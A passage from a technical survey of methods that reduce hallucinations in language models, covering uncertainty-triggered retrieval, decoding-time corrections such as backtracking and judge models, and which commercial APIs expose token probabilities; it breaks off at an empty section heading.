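Even a well-timed search usually makes the user wait, because the model stops writing until the documents arrive. A search over the internet typically takes 100 to 500 milliseconds, and an answer may need several searches. *Predictive Prefetching for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) reduces the delay by predicting when the model will become uncertain and searching while it is still writing.

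A small network uses the model's activations, attention weights and token probabilities to estimate the chance that entropy will exceed a threshold within the next ten tokens. If the chance is high, the system can wait up to five more tokens to get enough text for a good query. For example, "The main cause of the" is a poor query, but it may soon become "The main cause of the 2008 financial crisis". The system then checks whether documents it has already fetched cover the topic. If they don't, another small model writes a query, and the search runs in the background.

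Zhang and Pei trained these parts by having a model answer questions with and without documents. They counted a moment of high entropy as a reason to search only if the documents improved the final answer.

Using Llama 3.1 8B, they compared their system with one that stopped for every search. The table gives exact match scores and average delays on HotpotQA.

| Method | Exact match | Time to first token | Total time |
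|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 32.8 | 42 ms | 2.3 s |
| Stops for every search | 69.2 | 287 ms | 9.2 s |
| FLARE | 65.9 | 206 ms | 6.8 s |
| DRAGIN | 67.3 | 178 ms | 6.4 s |
| Predictive prefetching | 68.7 | 108 ms | 5.2 s |

Prefetching cut the total time by more than 40% but slightly lowered accuracy. Its exact match score was 0.9 points lower on two of the other three question sets and 0.5 points higher on the third. The exact match scores in the table are far higher than those other studies report for similar models on HotpotQA, so they are useful mainly for comparing these methods with each other.

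The network's forecasts of high entropy had an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.66 for a forecast based on current entropy alone. These figures measure how well the system predicts uncertainty, not how well it detects false statements. The network's most confident forecasts came an average of 8.7 tokens before the rise in entropy. At about 48 milliseconds per token, that leaves roughly 420 milliseconds for the search, and 78% of these searches finished in time.

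If the documents arrive late or the network fails to predict that they will be needed, the system stops and waits as usual. This happened at least once in 48% of the HotpotQA answers, but those answers took only 6.6 seconds on average because most of their searches had run in the background.

About four fifths of the extra errors on HotpotQA were on questions where one search depends on the result of another. For instance, the system needs to know who directed a film before it can search for the director's birthplace. A query written before the model has named the director is likely to be too vague. The method also requires access to the model's activations, so it can't be used with closed chatbots. A version that uses only token probabilities has a lower AUROC of 0.66.

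### Counting names in the training data

All these systems miss errors that the model makes with little sign of uncertainty. *QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model wrongly named Mario Camerini as the director of a film. DRAGIN gave a low uncertainty score to the name and a high one to "II", which the model had copied from the question.

QuCo-RAG counts how often names occur in the model's training data instead of using the model's confidence. The idea is that a model is unlikely to have learned much about a person its training data rarely mentions, and has no direct evidence for a link between two names that never appear together there.

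- **Before writing.** The system finds the names in the question and looks up how often each occurs in the training data. If the average is below 1,000, it searches with the question.
- **After each sentence.** A small model extracts the facts as two names and the relation between them, such as a film, "directed by" and a person. The system counts the passages of up to 1,000 tokens that contain both names. If there are none, it searches for the first name and the relation, and the model rewrites the sentence.

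The query leaves out the second name, so an incorrect director's name cannot skew the search. An index called Infini-gram can count names in 4 trillion tokens within milliseconds.

The researchers mainly used the OLMo 2 models, whose training data is public. The table compares QuCo-RAG's exact match score with the best score among FLARE, DRAGIN, ETC and SeaKR, which uses the model's activations.

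| Model | Questions | No search | One search | Best of the four | QuCo-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 2WikiMultihopQA | 20.1 | 23.7 | 25.3 | 32.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | HotpotQA | 22.6 | 29.7 | 25.1 | 35.3 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 2WikiMultihopQA | 28.5 | 28.9 | 29.7 | 41.7 |
| OLMo 2 13B | HotpotQA | 24.4 | 29.7 | 29.3 | 35.0 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 2WikiMultihopQA | 33.3 | 37.4 | 36.0 | 46.8 |
| OLMo 2 32B | HotpotQA | 22.0 | 29.5 | 30.8 | 41.6 |

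QuCo-RAG led by 5 to 12 points. In 16 of 18 comparisons, FLARE, DRAGIN and ETC did worse than a single search that used the question as the query.

Some of QuCo-RAG's lead may come from its queries, which differ from those of the other systems. A fairer test of the trigger compares QuCo-RAG using only its check before writing with a system that always searches once, because both use the question as the query. With OLMo 2 7B on 2WikiMultihopQA, QuCo-RAG with only this check scored 27.6 with 0.76 searches per question, while always searching once scored 23.7. Knowing how common the names were therefore helped the system skip harmful searches. Adding the check after each sentence raised the score to 32.7 with 2.61 searches per question.

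The counts also worked for models whose training data is secret, probably because large collections of web text overlap. Using counts from OLMo 2's training data, QuCo-RAG gave GPT-5-chat an exact-match score of 59.7 on 2WikiMultihopQA, compared with 51.0 with a single search. FLARE could not run on GPT-5-chat because of limits on the model's programming interface.

The usefulness of the model's own uncertainty depended on how common the names were. For names that occurred at most ten times in the training data, FLARE and DRAGIN scored almost the same as the model without any search, while QuCo-RAG scored 10 to 17 points higher. For names that occurred 11 to 1,000 times, methods based on the model's uncertainty became competitive. Min and colleagues suggest that the model has partly learned such facts, so its uncertainty is more informative. For more common names, these methods did worse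 again, probably because the model was overconfident.

FLARE also did fairly well on PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research. It raised OLMo 2 7B's accuracy from 55.2% to 63.4%. QuCo-RAG raised it to 66.4%, and FLARE generated nine times as many tokens as QuCo-RAG. DRAGIN and ETC did not improve the model's accuracy, although ETC's developers had found a gain on the same questions with Vicuna.

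Checking the counts can also miss errors, because two names can appear in the same passage even when the claimed relation between them is false. This is a particular problem for errors that come from strong associations, such as naming the wrong academic society for the computer scientist Sarita Adve. A scientist and a large society in the same field probably appear together somewhere, so the check would miss the mistake. The system can also raise a false alarm when the training data uses a different form of a name, such as "NYC" for "New York City". It has no useful counts for people or events that became known after the data was collected.

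### One search or several

*QuCo-RAG* argues that a model's own uncertainty is a poor guide to when it should search. *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) is more favourable to simple uncertainty scores. It compared 35 methods, including 27 general measures of uncertainty, using Llama 3.1 8B and 500 questions from each of six datasets.

Their procedure for the simple scores is shorter than FLARE's. The model answers the question from memory, and the system calculates a score, such as the highest entropy among the answer's tokens. A classifier trained on other questions then decides whether that score is too high. If it is, the system searches once, using the question as the query, and the model answers again.

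The table gives the percentage of responses that contained the correct answer. Questions in the first three sets are about single facts, and those in the last three require combining facts.

| Method | Natural Questions | SQuAD | TriviaQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 44.6 | 17.6 | 63.6 | 31.8 | 28.6 | 10.6 |
| Always search once | 49.6 | 31.2 | 61.0 | 37.4 | 41.0 | 10.0 |
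| FLARE | 45.0 | 23.8 | 64.8 | 42.4 | 37.2 | 9.0 |
| DRAGIN | 48.0 | 29.8 | 66.6 | 45.6 | 43.0 | 13.4 |
| Maximum entropy | 50.6 | 31.2 | 65.0 | 37.6 | 41.4 | 10.0 |

Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that uncertainty scores do better than the more complex systems on single-fact questions and about as well on other questions. The scores did do better on Natural Questions and SQuAD, but DRAGIN was slightly ahead on TriviaQA. The conclusion also somewhat overstates the results on 2WikiMultihopQA, where the best uncertainty score reached 38.4%, compared with 45.6% for DRAGIN. A single search cannot easily find a second fact when the query for it depends on the first.

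The simple scores required much less computation. Maximum entropy needed 1.2 to 2.0 model calls and at most one search per question, while DRAGIN needed 4.1 to 6.3 calls and two or three searches.

Entropy was most useful on TriviaQA, where the model could already answer many questions from memory and unnecessary documents lowered its accuracy. The system searched for only 22% of the questions, yet it answered more questions correctly overall than if it had always searched or never searched. On the questions that required combining facts, it searched at least 95% of the time, so its accuracy was almost the same as if it had always searched. Trying to answer from memory first therefore avoided few searches.

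The researchers also measured how well each method could predict whether the model would answer correctly without documents. Mean entropy had an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.74, compared with 0.51 to 0.62 for FLARE and 0.46 to 0.58 for DRAGIN, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. DRAGIN's good answers therefore probably come more from repeated searches and better queries than from recognising what the model doesn't know. This agrees with the FLARE experiments, in which the choice of query explained nearly all of the gain on 2WikiMultihopQA.

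*Decide Then Retrieve* (2026) also uses token probabilities to decide whether to search. On HotpotQA and Natural Questions, it found that the accuracy of answers from memory fell steadily as it included answers with higher uncertainty.

The decision to search may not require the model's uncertainty. *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG* (Marina, Ivanov and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, used the same six sets but based the decision on features of the question, including the number of Wikipedia page views for the people and things it mentions, how often their names occur in a large text collection, and whether it asks for a comparison or a count. On each set, at least one group of features did about as well as the uncertainty scores, without an extra call to the model. Adding uncertainty to the features brought no further improvement, which suggests that the two carry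 much of the same information. On 2WikiMultihopQA, methods that search several times still did clearly better.

All these methods leave much room for improvement. Marina and colleagues calculated that a system that always made the right decision about whether to search would answer 60.8% of Natural Questions correctly. Always searching gave 49.6%, and using maximum entropy to decide gave 50.6%, which is less than a tenth of the possible gain over always searching.

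### Models that decide for themselves

A chatbot can also start a search by writing a search command in its output. Jiang and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 to do this with instructions and examples. The model wrote too few commands, so they raised the logit of the opening bracket that begins each one. This version scored 42.4 on 2WikiMultihopQA, compared with 51.0 for the version that uses token probabilities.

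Newer models can search without such adjustments, but whether they do depends on the question's wording as well as on their internal knowledge. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) tested several models on questions that went beyond this knowledge. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 98% to 99% of the questions with a hint about time, such as "recent" or "2025", but on only 77% to 82% of those without one.

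Searching can also make answers worse. In the *QuCo-RAG* tests, giving GPT-5-chat its built-in web search lowered its exact-match score on HotpotQA from 37.7 to 19.8. Min and colleagues think the likely reasons are noisy search results and a search function not designed for such complex questions.

*Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable* (2026) uses confidence estimates to train models that search repeatedly. At each step, the method estimates whether the model can continue reliably with what it knows and has already found, and uses this estimate to teach the model when to search. The model learns to search too little if the estimates are too high and too much if they are too low.

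## Changing the choice of words during generation

A system can respond to a doubtful token by choosing different words instead of searching for documents. These methods change decoding, the step in which software picks tokens using the model's probabilities. According to the review *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a search supplies facts that the prompt lacks, while changing decoding only alters how existing evidence affects the prediction. Choosing different words can therefore correct a mistake only if the right answer is already in the model's parameters or in a document that the user supplied.

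### Deleting tokens and trying another path

*Correction with Backtracking Reduces Hallucination in Summarization* (Liu, Wan and colleagues, 2023) presents CoBa, a method for reducing hallucinations in summaries of news articles. A hallucination here is anything in the summary that the article does not support.

CoBa assumes that earlier words often lead the model to the wrong one. In one example, a document describes the writer's life with a dog but not where the writer lives. If a model begins its summary with "I live in", it has to name a place next. No place has a probability of 0.2 or more, so CoBa deletes "in" and tries "with", which leads to "I live with my dog".

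The researchers checked that probability drops at such points by running the model Flan-T5 XL over summaries in which people had marked the unsupported passages. The first token of an unsupported passage had an average probability of about 0.2, compared with 0.5 to 0.6 for supported tokens, though individual values varied widely.

CoBa works as follows:

1. The model proposes the next token.
2. The system flags the token if its probability is below a threshold, which was 0.2 for Flan-T5 and 0.3 for LLaMA. A stricter version, CoBa-d, also flags a token if its embedding (the list of numbers that represents it in the network) is too far from that of every token in the article.
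3. The system deletes a flagged token and looks for another at the same position. If none passes, it deletes the token before it as well and tries again from there.
4. If the summary is still unfinished after a set number of steps, ten times the maximum length, the system starts using ordinary greedy decoding. This happened in fewer than 3% of summaries at moderate thresholds.

Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step. If that token's probability is below the threshold, every alternative is below it too, and the system always goes back at least one token.

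The table shows AlignScore, an automatic measure from 0 to 1 of how well the article supports the summary.

| Model | Method | Newsroom | XSum | CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 XL | Greedy | 0.765 | 0.723 | 0.840 |
| Flan-T5 XL | CoBa | 0.821 | 0.752 | 0.869 |
| Flan-T5 XL | CoBa-d | 0.865 | 0.791 | 0.884 |
| LLaMA | Greedy | 0.701 | 0.798 | 0.750 |
| LLaMA | CoBa | 0.715 | 0.800 | 0.753 |
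| LLaMA | CoBa-d | 0.729 | 0.805 | 0.759 |

The gains were much smaller for LLaMA. Liu and colleagues attribute this to LLaMA's more faithful summaries, but its summaries were less faithful than Flan-T5's on two of the three datasets, as measured by AlignScore. The distance check contributed about as much as token probability or more. It favours words close to those in the article, which probably also raises scores on a measure of how well the article supports the summary.

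CoBa needs no second model and no training. The closest competing method, Lookahead, drafts a continuation for each of several candidate tokens before choosing one. Lookahead took 108 hours to write 5,000 summaries, while CoBa was more than ten times faster and achieved a similar AlignScore.

The distance check can also remove true details. One article referred to the football club Scunthorpe United only as "Scunthorpe". Greedy decoding added "United" and CoBa-d removed it, although the full name was correct.

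Later systems for describing images also delete and rewrite text, but they differ in how they stop a model from repeating an error. *Generate, but Verify* (2025) goes back to the last confident phrase, or to the end of the previous sentence if that fails, and samples again at a higher temperature without forbidding the rejected words. *Hallucinations Leave a Grounding Signature* (2026) blocks the rejected object's name and its synonyms, since the model could otherwise make the same mistake using a different word.

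### A larger model as the judge

Backtracking cannot catch errors the model makes with high confidence. In *Monitoring Decoding*, Chang, Cao and Lin (2025) therefore reject the model's own confidence as a test for errors. In their example, a model begins a wrong answer with "24" and gives that token an extremely high probability, so most of its sampled answers contain the same mistake. Replacing "24" with "It" leads the model to a correct answer.

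Their system uses a larger model from the same family as the judge. Each time the smaller model has written three tokens, the system calculates:

$$r = \sum_{s=1}^{3} w_s\,\frac{p^*_s}{p_s}$$

Here $p_s$ is the smaller model's probability for a token and $p^*_s$ is the larger model's. The token's weight $w_s$ is 1 divided by the number of tokens before that token, so earlier tokens count slightly more. The system accepts the three tokens if the weighted average of the ratios is above a threshold between 0 and 1.

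Suppose the smaller model gives a wrong year a probability of 0.90 and the larger model gives it 0.18, a ratio of 0.2. If the two tokens next to it have ratios of 1, the average is about 0.73, so a threshold of 0.8 would reject the group. But if one of those two tokens had a ratio of 4, the average would be about 1.7 and the wrong year would pass.

When the system rejects a group, it goes back to the start of the group and takes the smaller model's two most probable tokens. It extends each with two candidate next tokens, keeps the two highest-scoring paths, and repeats this until the paths are three tokens long. It then keeps the best path. The larger model adds no candidates, so the system cannot write the right name unless it is among the smaller model's top candidates.

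The table gives the percentage of correct answers with greedy decoding and with Monitoring Decoding.

| Model | Larger model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 70B | 64.8 → 72.1 | 36.6 → 40.5 | 24.2 → 27.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 70B | 72.4 → 80.8 | 39.6 → 47.4 | 81.4 → 85.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 27B | 54.0 → 64.6 | 23.0 → 31.0 | 60.9 → 79.9 |

These are large gains for a method that does not search, but they depend on a second model with about nine to fourteen times as many parameters. The comparison does not include the larger model answering alone, which might have been even more accurate.

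Chang and colleagues argue that only a few critical tokens cause hallucinations, but their system rewrote 10% to 39% of tokens, depending on the model and task. On TriviaQA, it rewrote 18% to 38%.

With Llama 2, Monitoring Decoding took 5.7 times as long per token as greedy decoding, though the paper's figures for tokens per second imply a smaller slowdown of about 2.7 times. Methods that sample or revise whole answers took 9 to 16 times as long, but the speed test used eight samples, while the accuracy tests used four.

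The ratio can also favour a bad replacement. Suppose the right year is 1816, and the smaller model gives it a probability of 0.90 and 1814 a probability of 0.02. The larger model gives them 0.92 and 0.04. Both models give 1816 a much higher probability, but its ratio is 1.02 and the ratio for 1814 is 2. If a neighbouring token causes the system to rewrite the group, the wrong year gets the higher score.

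### Scoring tokens by how well they fit

Zhu, Rong and Luo (2026), in *Token-Guard*, use only one model and combine its token probabilities with its activations. They score every candidate token as follows:

$$\text{token score} = 0.6\cos(\mathbf{h}, \bar{\mathbf{h}}) + 0.4\,p$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the list of activations for the candidate at the network's second-to-last layer, and $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$ is the average for the tokens already accepted. The cosine measures how similar the two are, and p is the candidate's probability. The system keeps the highest-scoring candidate that reaches 0.4.

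A candidate with a cosine of 0.7 passes whatever its probability, because the cosine alone adds 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 to its score. Probability also has little influence on the choice between similar candidates. If 1816 has a probability of 0.41 and 1815 has 0.38, the difference adds only 0.012 to the score of 1816, and 1815 would still score higher if its cosine were more than 0.02 greater. The cosine measures how well a token fits the preceding text, and a wrong year may fit as well as the right one.

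Token-Guard then groups the accepted tokens into segments and scores each segment:

$$\text{segment score} = 0.5\,T + 0.3\,C + 0.2\,A$$

T is a weighted average of the token scores, C measures how smoothly the activations change from one token to the next, and A measures how similar the segment is to the input. Token probability makes up 40% of the token score, which makes up half of the segment score, so token probability has a weight of only 20% in the decision about a segment.

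The system accepts segments that score at least 0.75 and discards those below 0.55. For a segment in between, it rewrites the lowest-scoring token and its two neighbours, up to three times. It then assembles the accepted segments into an answer and checks their consistency. If that check keeps failing, it returns "cannot answer".

The researchers tested Token-Guard on seven sets of questions, nearly all of which come with a passage that contains the answer. The table shows F1, which here measures the word overlap between an answer and the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100. Self-RAG, the comparison in the third column, retrieves evidence and critiques its own answer.

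| Question set | Llama 3.1 8B | With Self-RAG | With Token-Guard | Qwen3 8B | With Token-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinanceBench | 16.0 | 42.7 | 30.8 | 26.7 | 45.4 |
| RAGTruth | 14.7 | 32.9 | 43.9 | 36.1 | 45.9 |
| CovidQA | 32.3 | 42.5 | 47.6 | 42.6 | 44.0 |
| DROP, history | 44.2 | 50.1 | 68.5 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| DROP, American football | 39.1 | 45.3 | 58.1 | 57.0 | 67.7 |
| PubMedQA | 9.6 | 43.2 | 29.7 | 22.5 | 28.9 |
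| HaluEval | 42.2 | 86.7 | 78.5 | 59.8 | 74.2 |
| Average | 28.3 | 51.8 | 51.0 | 44.3 | 54.0 |

Token-Guard outperformed the plain model on every dataset, but part of the gain came from its prompts, which instruct the model to rely on the passage and specify the answer format. On DROP history and RAGTruth, the average F1 was 56.2 for the full system, 43.9 without these prompts and 37.3 without token scoring. Zhu and colleagues also report that selecting tokens by probability alone worked less well than selecting them by Token-Guard's combined score.

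Word overlap is an imprecise measure of truth. Asked for a genus of moth, Token-Guard correctly answered "Indogrammodes", but this counted as wrong because the reference answer was the name of the family. Token-Guard also made real errors, such as naming Buddhism as the least common religion in Greater Manchester when the passage gave the population as 0.2% Buddhist and 0.1% Sikh.

Token-Guard is slow. On four of the question sets, it averaged 113 seconds and about 12,100 generated tokens per question, compared with less than 10 seconds and about 780 tokens when the model reasoned step by step without it. It also cannot supply knowledge that the model lacks, which the researchers give as the reason for its smaller improvements on biomedical questions.

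### A detector inside the generation loop

When the user supplies a document, a system can compare each candidate token with that document before the model writes it. In the TU Wien thesis *Real-time Prevention of Factual Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Beccard (2026) built such a system, LettucePrevent. At each step, a detector examines the most probable candidates. The system sharply lowers the logit of any candidate the detector flags as unsupported, and the model then chooses from the adjusted probabilities.

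The system uses token-level confidence to decide when to run the detector. If the probability of the most likely candidate is above a set threshold, the system skips the check to save time.

LettucePrevent has two main detectors. The first is a simple rule that rejects any number that is not in the document. The second is a language model with 68 million parameters, trained to mark unsupported statements. The table gives results on prompts from RAGTruth, from *LettucePrevent* (2026), an article about the system. Another automatic detector counted the unsupported spans.

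| Model | Unsupported numbers | Extra time | Unsupported spans | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 68 → 23 | 5% | 1,808 → 1,741 | 102% |
| Mistral 7B | 157 → 22 | 9% | 2,232 → 2,269 | 144% |
| Llama 2 7B | 71 → 25 | 6% | 2,837 → 2,082 | 742% |

The number rule removed 65% to 86% of unsupported numbers written in digits. Some models switched to writing numbers as words, which the rule cannot detect. The reduction was 52% to 65% when numbers written as words were included. Some forbidden digits still appeared, probably because the software developed several versions of the answer at once and a rejected number could return through another version.

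The trained detector reduced unsupported spans by 26.6% with Llama 2, but the changes for the other two models were small enough to be due to chance. *LettucePrevent* attributes this difference to tokenisation, because each family of models splits words into tokens in its own way. Beccard trained the detector on text split by the Llama 3.1 tokeniser, so a model that splits words differently gives it unfamiliar fragments. According to the article, only Llama 2's splits matched those in the training data.

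Tokenisation may not be the whole explanation. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and Llama 3.1 has about 128,000, so their tokenisation can only partly match. Llama 2 was also the only model for which the detector ran at every step. The system skipped the check when the top candidate's probability was above 0.99 for Qwen and above 0.80 for Mistral, and the skipped steps may have included confident errors. The detector was also weak, with a recall of at most 44%.

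*PrefixNLI* (2026) had better results with a detector trained to judge unfinished text. When this detector guided the choice of words in summaries, Llama 3.2 3B matched the faithfulness and speed of the 8-billion-parameter model from the same family while using half the memory. Detectors used during generation can therefore work on more than numbers, at least for summaries.

The number rule can block correct answers, a problem the table does not show. Suppose a document gives a company's revenue as 2,400 million in 2021 and 3,100 million in 2022, and the user asks how much it grew. The right answer is 700 million, but the rule blocks it because 700 does not appear in the document. The rule would allow the wrong answer "2,400 million" because that figure does appear. The article recommends the rule for copying figures from documents and advises against using it for arithmetic.

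### How rechoosing can make an answer worse

A system that rejects low-confidence tokens may replace a true statement with a confident error if it has no document to check against. Suppose a painter studied in Paris and never met Edgar Degas. A model has written "She studied" and gives "in" a probability of 0.60 and "under" 0.40. After "in", it gives Paris 0.28, Rome 0.26, Munich 0.24 and Vienna 0.22. After "under", it gives Degas 0.85, because he is often mentioned with painters of the period in its training text. The system may therefore reject "in Paris", which is true, and write "under Degas", which is false.

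| Continuation | First word | Name | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| in Paris (true) | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| under Degas (false) | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.34 |

Greedy decoding produces "in Paris". A backtracking system with a probability threshold of 0.3 rejects all four cities because each falls below the threshold. It then deletes "in" and writes "under Degas", whose tokens both pass. The new sentence is false, even though it is twice as probable as the old one.

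Replacing a token without going back has a different drawback, because the earlier words may make sense only with the rejected token. *AdapTrack* (2025) gives an example from programming. A model gave "matrix" a probability of 60%, almost entirely because "matrix_rank" was a likely continuation, but that function was not available. Blocking "rank" left "matrix" in place, even though the model should have chosen "matrix" only 0.55% of the time once "matrix_rank" was ruled out, according to the paper's calculation.

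Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, tested how probability relates to correctness in general. They compared eight decoding methods, most of which favour more probable text, on six sets of tasks, including mathematics, programming and medical questions. The models had at most 8 billion parameters.

- Across different questions in the same set, more probable answers were usually more likely to be correct. The link was strongest in mathematics.
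- Changing a method's settings almost always made its answers more probable, but they became less accurate about as often as they became more accurate.
- Among several answers to the same question, probability had no consistent relationship with correctness.

A detector compares answers to different questions, so it can benefit from the first pattern. Choosing between "Paris" and "Rome" means comparing answers to the same question, where probability was a poor guide. The tests did not focus on names and dates, but they show that a signal useful for warning of errors does not necessarily help choose a better answer.

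Results on chat models are also discouraging for methods that adjust token choices. Sun (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, tested 15 methods, though not the four systems described above. One was DoLa, which favours tokens whose probability rises between a network's early and late layers. Its developers had reported gains of 12 to 17 percentage points on TruthfulQA with early LLaMA models, but in Sun's test with Llama 3 8B, its best version scored 1 point below greedy decoding. Two other established methods scored 2 points below, as did a trained add-on that adjusted the logits, when tested on the full set of 817 questions. Differences this small could be due to chance, but they are not evidence of a gain. In the tests by Chang and colleagues, DoLa did worse than greedy decoding in 11 of 12 comparisons.

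Asking the model to reason before it answered helped more, adding 12 points on 200 TruthfulQA questions and 5.6 points on TriviaQA. Some gains depended on which model judged the answers. When Llama 3 criticised and revised its own answers, one judge scored the revised answers 3.1 points higher than the originals, while GPT-6 Astra scored the same revised answers 3.9 points lower than the originals. Chang and colleagues report TruthfulQA gains of 4 to 7 points for Monitoring Decoding, but these rely on a single judge, GPT-4o.

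*Improve Decoding Factuality by Token-wise Cross Layer Entropy of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a decoding method but states that such methods "can only amplify model's inherent knowledge". If the model lacks a fact, the system has to retrieve a document or decline to answer.

A method that raises the average score can still make some correct answers wrong. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* recommends reporting which correct answers become wrong. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) did this for a small Qwen3 model, with a larger model correcting its choices at selected tokens. It found that repairs were the main effect, with 152 of 400 problems going from no correct answer in eight attempts to at least one. The average scores for CoBa, Monitoring Decoding and Token-Guard do not show how many correct statements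 each method replaced with false ones.

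## Deployed chatbots: access to probabilities, delay, and what readers are shown

Most of the methods described so far need the chatbot's token probabilities, which the companies behind the leading commercial models now often withhold. Developers who can get them must still decide how long readers should wait for a check and how to mark statements that remain doubtful.

### Which models return token probabilities

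OpenAI supplies token probabilities (logprobs) only for answers that a model writes without reasoning first. *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove any request for logprobs unless reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists the lack of logprobs among the changes that came with Astra in September 2026 but gives no reason.

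Where logprobs are available, a developer can ask for up to 20 of the most probable tokens at each position. The model may return fewer, according to OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion*.

Some developers have had trouble getting even two alternative tokens. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, developers reported that GPT-5.1 returned the logprob of each token it wrote and up to five alternatives. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the logprob of the written token, but a request for two or more alternatives caused a server error. GPT-5.4 later accepted a request for 20, while GPT-5.4 mini still failed. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer who wanted a quick confidence score for classification labels got an empty list whenever the model had to answer in a fixed data format. Without the alternatives, a system cannot calculate entropy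 or CCP.

Google used to offer similar access more widely. Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* (2025) explains how to request between 1 and 20 alternatives per token on Vertex AI, its cloud service. But in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a post on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt reported that these models returned no logprobs, although Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. The reply was that the omission is intended and applies to all 3.X models. A forum reply is weaker evidence than a reference page, and this one doesn't cover Gemini 4.

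Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes an interface for testing Claude with software written for OpenAI's models. The interface ignores requests for token log probabilities (logprobs) without reporting an error, so a program can appear to work while receiving no confidence data. The page covers only this interface, which lacks several features of Anthropic's own interface.

| Model | Token probabilities | Alternatives per token |
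|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | None |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning turned off | Up to 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | Up to 20 |
| Gemini 3.X | No | None |
| Claude, through the OpenAI-compatible interface | No | None |
| Models with downloadable weights | Yes | The whole vocabulary |

A developer who runs a model from downloaded weights has none of these limits and can read the probability of every token in the vocabulary. The developer can also read two things that logprobs cannot replace, the activations that probes need and, with slower software, the attention weights that DRAGIN and Focus need.

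Twenty alternatives are enough for some methods. CCP usually uses ten, and the WEPR classifier needs about the same number. Gabriel and Wang calculated their first-token score from 100 candidates, so a developer who can see only 20 could only approximate it.

Some early results are now hard to repeat. Several of the studies described earlier used GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4, which OpenAI scheduled to shut down on October 23, 2026. OpenAI still lists GPT-4.1, whose logprobs Villani and colleagues tested, without a shutdown date.

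### The price of turning off reasoning

GPT-6 Sol provides token probabilities only when its reasoning is turned off, and reasoning tends to make answers more accurate. Suppose that turning it off raises the number of false details in a long answer from 10 in 100 to 15. In tests by Obeso and colleagues, token entropy caught 30% of errors in long answers, at a 10% false positive rate. Catching 30% of the 15 would leave 10 or 11, even if every error caught were corrected. The developer would pay for the checks and get about as many errors as with reasoning on.

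The numbers in this example are invented, and the comparison could favor either model. On short trivia questions, token entropy caught 55% of errors. At that rate, about 7 of the 15 errors would remain. A developer therefore has to compare a reasoning model without the signal and a non-reasoning model with it on the questions that users ask. Access to logprobs for reasoned answers would not fully solve this, since a final answer often just repeats the reasoning.

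### What a developer can do without probabilities

The simplest substitute for token probabilities is to ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. OpenAI's chat completion interface can return up to 128 answers per request and charges for the tokens in all of them. Anthropic's compatibility interface returns one answer per request, so a developer has to resend the question for each answer.

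A handful of samples gives only a rough estimate of the underlying probability. If a model would write "1816" with a probability of 0.41, ten independent answers contain that year about four times on average, but the count is between two and six in only about 90% of such sets. A system that flags any date appearing in fewer than half the answers would therefore sometimes fail to flag 1816.

The developer may also have little control over how much the answers vary. GPT-6 Astra does not accept a custom temperature, so nobody outside OpenAI can raise it to make different answers appear more often. Althoubi found that reasoning also makes agreement between answers less informative.

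For long answers, a better substitute is probably to run the chatbot's text through a model with downloadable weights and score each token with a probe. Obeso and colleagues' probes worked almost as well on text from another model, and the model with the probe has to process the answer only once. However, the developer needs both the computing power to run that model and labelled answers to train the probe.

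A developer can ask the chatbot to state its confidence as a number, which requires no extra equipment, but the stated number was the weakest of the scores Gabriel and Wang compared. A developer can also skip the confidence estimate and search for evidence on every detail, as EVER does.

### Text that is already on the screen

Chatbots usually stream their answers, showing readers each piece of text soon after the model writes it. This makes a long answer feel fast, but readers may see an error before it can be corrected. For example, the low probability on "Jupiter, Florida" is available as soon as the model writes it, but the evidence that the birthplace is wrong arrives a second or more later.

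A system can hold each sentence back until its checks are complete, so the reader never sees the mistakes it corrects but waits longer for the text. Alternatively, it can show the sentence immediately and correct it on screen, for example by striking out "Jupiter, Florida" and adding "Austin, Texas". The reader then gets the text sooner and can see what changed, but may miss the correction after copying the sentence or looking away. An application that reads its answers aloud can only add a spoken correction.

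LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to models from many companies, lets developers add filters called guardrails. A guardrail can block a streamed answer but can rewrite an answer only if it is not streamed.

Two features introduced with GPT-6 could help with checks during generation. OpenAI lets the model continue working while an outside tool runs, so it doesn't have to stop writing during a search. Developers can also send new instructions, including corrections, while the model is still answering. A separate fact-checker could monitor the output and send a correction to keep a false birthplace from affecting later sentences. The correction would not change the sentence already on the screen. For Astra, the fact-checker would also have to choose what to check without token probabilities.

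### A delay budget for one sentence

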